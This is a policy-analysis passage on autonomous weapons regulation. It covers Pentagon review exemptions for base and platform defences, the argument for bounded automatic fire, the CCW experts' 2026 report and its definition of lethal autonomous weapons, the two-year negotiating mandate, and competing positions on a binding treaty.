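The definitions may change as well. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap, but favoured updating the existing definitions over replacing them. Even a small update could widen the exemptions without changing the list. If "operator-supervised" included a weapon whose operator receives a report every ten minutes, many more weapons would qualify.

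The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes systems in which AI "initiates actions" while a person monitors. That phrase covers both engaging a target and proposing one for an operator to approve. If the system engages targets, the directive would class it as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it would need senior review unless an exemption applied. If it only proposes them, the directive would class it as semi-autonomous and would not require the review.

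Demand for approvals is also about to grow. On 30 September, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a path to a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The next day, the acting Secretary of the Army issued guidance that includes faster fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The guidance covers far more than defending bases, so either these programmes will have to go through review or the Pentagon will face pressure to exempt them.

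### The case for bounded defence

The argument for letting a site's defences fire without approval has four premises:

- Some attacks come too fast, or in too great numbers, for a person to approve each shot.
- The zone holds few civilians.
- The targets are distinctive objects, such as missiles.
- A person can stop the system.

Mortar shells and fast missiles arrive too quickly for a crew to approve each shot, but a propeller-driven drone can give the crew minutes to decide. The same gun may face both. If the crew switches to automatic fire because missiles might come, it also gives up the chance to approve or refuse fire on a slow drone that arrives first. A commander can limit automatic fire to fast objects if the system has such a setting.

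Large attacks are harder to handle because the attacker decides how many drones to send. An enemy with a few dozen cheap drones can force a crew to choose between letting some through and letting the weapon fire without the crew's approval.

Speed alone also doesn't justify these weapons, because a shot can be wrong even when nobody has time to approve it. A guard who has half a second to identify a noise behind a door is not entitled to shoot through it just because time is short. Defenders of the weapons need the other premises to show that the weapons will rarely hit the wrong thing.

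Whether the zone holds few civilians depends on the site and the hour. A desert airstrip might have few at night, but a working port never will. An army may also check for civilians once and rely on the result for months, or check the engagement zone and forget the hazard area around it. In Gaza, a briefing treated the zone as having few civilians because the army had ordered civilians to leave.

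Missiles are distinctive, but the weapon fires at whatever its software labels as a missile, and Patriot's software gave that label to a Tornado. "Materiel" is also far broader than "distinctive objects", since it includes trucks, fishing boats and airliners. A defender of the exemption can fairly reply that the C-RAM gun's target profile is much narrower than the exemption allows, but the airliner's protection then comes from the people who set the profile rather than from the exemption.

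The Patriot cases and the experiments on automation bias suggest that an operator with a working stop switch may still lack the time or the evidence to use it.

This last premise also conflicts with the one about speed. If a missile arrives too fast for an operator to approve the shot, it usually arrives too fast for the operator to veto it. A defender of the argument can instead adopt a weaker premise, that a person can stop the weapon between attacks or after its first mistake. That is often true, and the ability is useful. But it doesn't protect the first aircraft that the weapon wrongly selects, whose safety depends entirely on how few harmless things are in the zone and how well the target profile excludes them.

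The American exemptions do not require all four premises to hold:

| Premise | Exemption for bases and crewed platforms | Exemption for uncrewed platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks outpace approval | Required, roughly | Not required |
| Few civilians in the zone | Not required | Not required |
| Distinctive targets | Materiel only | Materiel only |
| A person can stop the system | Required | Required |

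The most worrying gap is that the exemption sets no condition about civilians. The law of war still requires commanders to take precautions, and lawyers still review the weapon, but the official check on "risks to non-targets" is part of the senior review, which exempt weapons skip. The Pentagon could easily fix this by requiring the written finding behind each exemption to describe the traffic in which the weapon can operate safely.

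A gun that fires only at mortar shells over thinly settled desert, the same gun shooting at slow drones in a port, and the uncrewed boat in the strait could all qualify for an exemption. The argument succeeds for the gun in the desert. It is much weaker in the port, because there is usually time to ask a person and there are many gulls and helicopters the gun could hit by mistake. On the boat, even the ability to stop the gun depends on a radio link.

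### What the UN experts agreed

Many governments want international limits that do not depend on each army's own policy. They have discussed such limits in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Its protocols already cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

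From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on the elements of a possible instrument. Their draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, contained limits very close to an operating envelope. The people responsible for a weapon would have to be able to anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". The draft also called for limiting weapons to "a defined perimeter". It would have prevented a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example through machine learning in the field, without human intervention. It would also have required a way to deactivate the weapon in time, a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself, or both.

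These limits go further than the American rule on time and area. Neither text sets numbers, but the draft would have required the commander to restrict the operation itself, whereas the directive requires the weapon to follow whatever the commander intended. Under the draft, an investigator could have asked what limits the commander had set and whether they were tight enough to keep the effects under control.

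The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of a later preparatory meeting at which the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the outcome. Some of the wording changed in the final days. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists new suggestions from the chair on the central paragraph, dated 31 August, and a revised draft report, dated 3 September.

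Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the result of the talks "significantly watered down" and says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on weakening it. By its account, the final text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. The December draft had required "due regard" for ethical considerations, but the final text no longer mentions them. It also drops references to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and narrows the scope from international law in general to humanitarian law.

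Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so its descriptions warrant some caution, but it lists specific deletions. The limits on target types, duration and area are not among them, which suggests that these limits survived in some form, though perhaps not in the December wording.

For weapons at fixed sites, losing the references to design and development could matter more than losing the one to ethics. Engineers have to add the strongest limits, such as mechanical stops and separate monitors, when they build or install the weapon. Rules that cover only its use leave more to written orders. The report still covers legal reviews of weapons, in which lawyers can ask about such devices before an army buys the weapon.

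### Does the definition include a base-defence gun?

Paragraph 25 of the final report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that "is capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target with deadly results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, reproduces the full wording.

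The definition appears to cover a gun that shoots down mortar shells, even though such a gun doesn't normally kill anyone. According to an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. The Phalanx's purpose is to stop missiles, but it has killed four people in a Learjet, so it is capable of causing loss of life.

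The definition excludes some weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that this means a group picked by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the definition still covers the system. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction, counting a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific target group, but not a particular model of aircraft. "Anything falling towards the base like a mortar shell" is a class, so the C-RAM gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under both definitions.

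Sari's main worry is how to decide which components belong to such a system. A draft of June 2026 referred to "functionally integrated" components, which would have covered only the parts a weapon needs to operate. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have been excluded, because the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together. The chair said this meant the same thing and that delegations were less likely to interpret it differently, but Sari doubts it. In a network, one sensor may detect an object, a second may confirm it, and any of several weapons may fire. The combination can change from one engagement to the next.

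If sensors in such a network count as parts of an autonomous weapon, states may have to give them the legal review that the First Additional Protocol requires for new weapons. This could become absurd for a weather station, but it is quite reasonable for a distant radar that supplies tracks to a base's guns, since a false track can still lead to a wrongful engagement. Now that the Pentagon exempts networked defences from senior review, a reviewer who looked only at the gun would miss much of what determines when it fires.

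### The two-year mandate

The expert group left the legal status of its text to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. They will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

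The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. She acknowledged that the UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Support for negotiations is broad, but the published counts measure different things:

| Count | What it measures | Source |
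|---|---|---|
| 76 states, 70 of them CCW members | Support for moving to negotiations, as of September | Human Rights Watch |
| About 100 | Support for binding rules fairly soon, at the November conference | Khaama Press |
| 163 | Support for a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October calling for negotiations | ICRC, quoted by Anews |

The 70 members are about 55% of the convention's 128, enough to win a majority vote, but the convention decides by consensus. Before the conference, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty but failed to get consensus. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The same states can block a binding protocol in 2028. Their opponents could negotiate a treaty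 outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but neither the United States nor Russia ever joined the mine treaty.

### Three positions on new rules

The first position is that existing humanitarian law is enough. The United States and Russia have long taken roughly this view, and Türkiye set out a detailed version of it on the last day of the experts' talks. Türkiye's delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the agreed text created no new obligations. Türkiye reads the word "must" in the text as restating a state's existing duties, and it does not read the references to human control and judgement as requiring constant direct control of a weapon. It also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

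Supporters of this position argue that distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to every weapon, including ones not yet invented. They add that a treaty written around today's technology could go out of date, or forbid a weapon that would have hit fewer civilians than a frightened gunner. But the general rules leave a lot of room for disagreement about autonomous weapons. For example, some lawyers hold that an attack begins only when a target sets the weapon off. On that reading, a commander could leave a weapon on for weeks without anyone clearly breaking a rule.

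The ICRC and many of the states that support negotiations want binding prohibitions and restrictions. The ICRC's 2021 proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects users cannot adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, within limits on area, duration and number of strikes. Armies could use them only where there are no civilians, and under the supervision of someone able to intervene and switch them off.

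These restrictions would turn many of the conditions assumed in the case for bounded defence into legal duties, including distinctive targets, few civilians and a person who can stop the weapon. Anyone who justifies a base-defence gun by claiming that it meets these conditions should have little reason to object to a law that requires them.

Read strictly, a rule against using autonomous weapons where civilians are present would forbid interception systems in the places where they protect the most civilians. Iron Dome, for example, intercepts rockets on their way to Israeli towns, and the C-RAM gun guarded the Green Zone in the middle of Baghdad. A treaty would need to allow interception over a town when the attack is likely to do more harm than the debris. The exception should cover only weapons aimed at incoming munitions, because otherwise any army holding a town could claim it.

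The ICRC's package includes a ban on weapons that target people, which a state could also adopt alone. Stop Killer Robots wants this ban, a ban on weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on the rest. The dignity argument is one reason for the ban on targeting people. Anews reported that the UN human rights office gave another before the November conference, warning that these weapons could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. Criminals would find such guns harder to buy if no government could lawfully order them, even though criminals themselves will not obey a treaty.

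The main objection to the ban is Velez-Green's worry that a mass assault would overwhelm the operators. A country that fears such an assault would have to keep enough operators for all of its guns. Supporters of the ban accept that burden, which is smaller than it sounds because the ban would not cover remote-controlled guns.

The three positions would treat four weapons in these ways:

| Weapon firing without approval | Existing law only | A ban on targeting people and nothing else | The ICRC's full package |
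|---|---|---|---|
| Base gun, mortar shells only | Lawful with precautions | Lawful with precautions | Lawful within limits, though doubtful over a town |
| Uncrewed boat's gun, any small boat | Depends on the traffic | The same | Probably banned |
| Border gun, people | Disputed | Banned | Banned |
| Launcher whose software revises its own target profile | Probably unlawful if nobody can foresee its targets | The same | Banned if its users cannot predict its effects |

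The positions overlap most on the base gun. All of them allow an army to use it against mortar shells in open country, and all accept that humanitarian law applies to it. They also overlap somewhat on weapons that target people. The Pentagon already treats these as a special case and has excluded them from its site-defence exemptions since 2012. However, it would allow such a weapon after senior review, while the ICRC would never allow one.

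Any of these rules would be hard to check. As with the South Korean sentry gun, a locked setting may be the only difference between a weapon that needs approval and one that does not. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack. Limits on place, time and number of shots are easier to investigate, because a weapon can log its position, settings and every round it fires. Investigators would still need the army to hand over the log, and they might also need to see the software to judge the target profile. Türkiye has put on record that it does not read the experts' report as requiring any state to share source code or training data.
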